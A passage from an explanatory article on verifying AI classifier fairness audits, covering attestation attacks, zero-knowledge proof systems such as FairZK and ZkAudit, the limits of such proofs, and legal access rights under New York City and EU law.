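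Physical access to the machine remains a problem. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory. It extracted the keys that some Intel and AMD processors use to sign their statements. An operator who houses the machine could use such a key to make a false statement about which classifier is running, while an auditor who houses it might be able to extract the weights. A third party that both sides trust could keep the machine instead, an arrangement similar to NIST's.

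### Proving a fairness figure with cryptography

Cryptography lets auditors check an operator's figures without trusting a chip or a laboratory. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the operator can't later find different weights that produce the same code. The operator then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that a calculation on the committed weights gave a certain result.

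An audit could follow these steps:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The auditor supplies test inputs that the operator hasn't seen.
3. The operator runs the classifier and reports the number of flagged inputs in each group.
4. The operator proves that the committed weights produce those numbers.
5. During normal use, the operator proves that randomly selected answers also came from those weights.

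The operator must make the commitment before seeing the test inputs, because otherwise it could train a classifier to do well on them. Without the last step, the operator could prove that one classifier is fair and use another.

Proving every answer separately can be slow. If each proof took ten seconds, an audit with 4,600 inputs would take nearly 13 hours. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by calculating a measure of fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, without running the classifier on a particular dataset. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

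The hiring tool from the previous section shows how summary information can be enough. Its gap between men and women is the difference between its acceptance rates for applicants with and without degrees, multiplied by the difference between the shares of men and women who have degrees:

(0.50 − 0.10) × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.16

or 16 percentage points. The first bracket depends only on the tool and the second only on the applicants.

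A deep network doesn't allow such a simple exact calculation, so *FairZK* derives bounds on its fairness. Part of the calculation uses the spectral norm of a weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a difference between two inputs. *FairZK* reports tighter bounds than earlier ones, but they still have to cover unfavourable cases, so the real gap may be much smaller. An auditor who wants the actual false positive rate for non-native writers would still need test texts.

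FairProof, published by Chhavi Yadav and co-authors in 2024, gives each customer a certificate about their own decision. The certificate shows how much the customer's other details could vary before a change of sex or race might alter the outcome. FairProof was designed for small, fully connected networks. OATH, a system from the same year by Olive Franzese and co-authors, checks group fairness on a sample of the answers real customers received. Its developers report that it works for networks with tens of millions of parameters and runs 1,343 times faster than earlier work on neural networks.

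Checking a sample can be enough to catch widespread cheating. If an operator uses the wrong weights for 1% of its answers, the chance that 300 random checks include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This is true whether the service has given 100,000 answers or 100 million. But a sample would probably miss an operator who cheated only a few people.

ZkAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and co-authors described in 2024, also covers training. The operator commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on those data produced the weights. The operator can then use further proofs to answer questions about the data or the weights. ZkAudit keeps the weights secret but reveals the network's design. If that design identifies a public backbone, attackers can use the backbone to prepare a transfer attack.

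### What a proof says about the data

An operator can prove that it did the calculation correctly even if the inputs don't represent the people the classifier affects. At the second company in the hiring example, 60% of both men and women had degrees, so the gap was zero. If the first company used the second company's figures, it could give a valid proof of a zero gap, although its real gap was 16 points.

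A proof also cannot show whether a person wrote a text that the auditor labelled as human-written, or whether a photograph is labelled with the right skin type. An auditor can commit to a dataset so that nobody changes it later, but this does not correct any wrong labels.

The proof also covers only the parts of the system included in the calculation. If an operator proves the network's scores but not the threshold, it could still change the classifier's decisions by moving the threshold afterwards. Preprocessing left out of the proof, such as cropping an image or removing non-breaking spaces, could also change the result. These proof systems generally use fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a set precision, so the deployed classifier has to round them the same way or some of its answers may differ from the proven ones.

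Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when an auditor has good data but doesn't trust the operator's answers. NIST doesn't need them for its own measurements, because it runs the software itself, but they would help show that a company's customers use the same version NIST tested.

### Legal rights of access in late 2026

These methods still depend on the operator's cooperation unless a law requires it. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to automated hiring tools since 2023, with enforcement beginning that July. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before using it, and must publish a summary. Cen and Alur call this an external audit, because the auditor is independent but works for the organisation under review. The law does not give journalists, applicants or academic researchers a right of access.

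Its central measure is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. In the hiring example, the ratio for women is 26/42, or 0.62. Auditors have to calculate it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but they don't have to measure how often the tool rejects qualified people.

Compliance seems to have been poor. In 2024, Lucas Wright and co-authors checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers have considerable freedom to decide whether theirs do. Fines are at most $1,500 per violation, according to Cen and Alur.

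The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some outsiders a direct right of access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 29, 2025, researchers have been able to apply for non-public data. The national regulator must approve them, and they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks or measures against those risks. They must also protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

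A study of whether a platform's filter wrongly removes more posts in one dialect than in others could qualify. But the Act gives researchers access to data, so it is less clear whether they could demand to run new test posts through the filter. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if access would create significant security vulnerabilities or expose trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative. A platform worried about evasion could therefore offer counts or a secure research interface instead of scores.

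The same platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Cen and Alur note that a firm can't audit one platform for more than ten years in a row, and that fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission has stronger powers than researchers and can order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms. None of this applies to a company that only sells a detector, however widely schools or newsrooms use it.

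The EU's AI Act covers some of those other systems, but it gives access to authorities, not the public. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including recruitment, emotion recognition and many kinds of biometric identification. Its list of high-risk biometric uses excludes software that only confirms someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock. A social network's detector of AI-generated images generally isn't high-risk either.

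For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data where necessary. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. An outside certification body can request access to the trained model, including its parameters, if it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking compliance. But most developers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, and outside certification is mainly relevant to biometric systems.

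Most of the duties this access would help enforce don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them shortly before then. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and biometrics, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.
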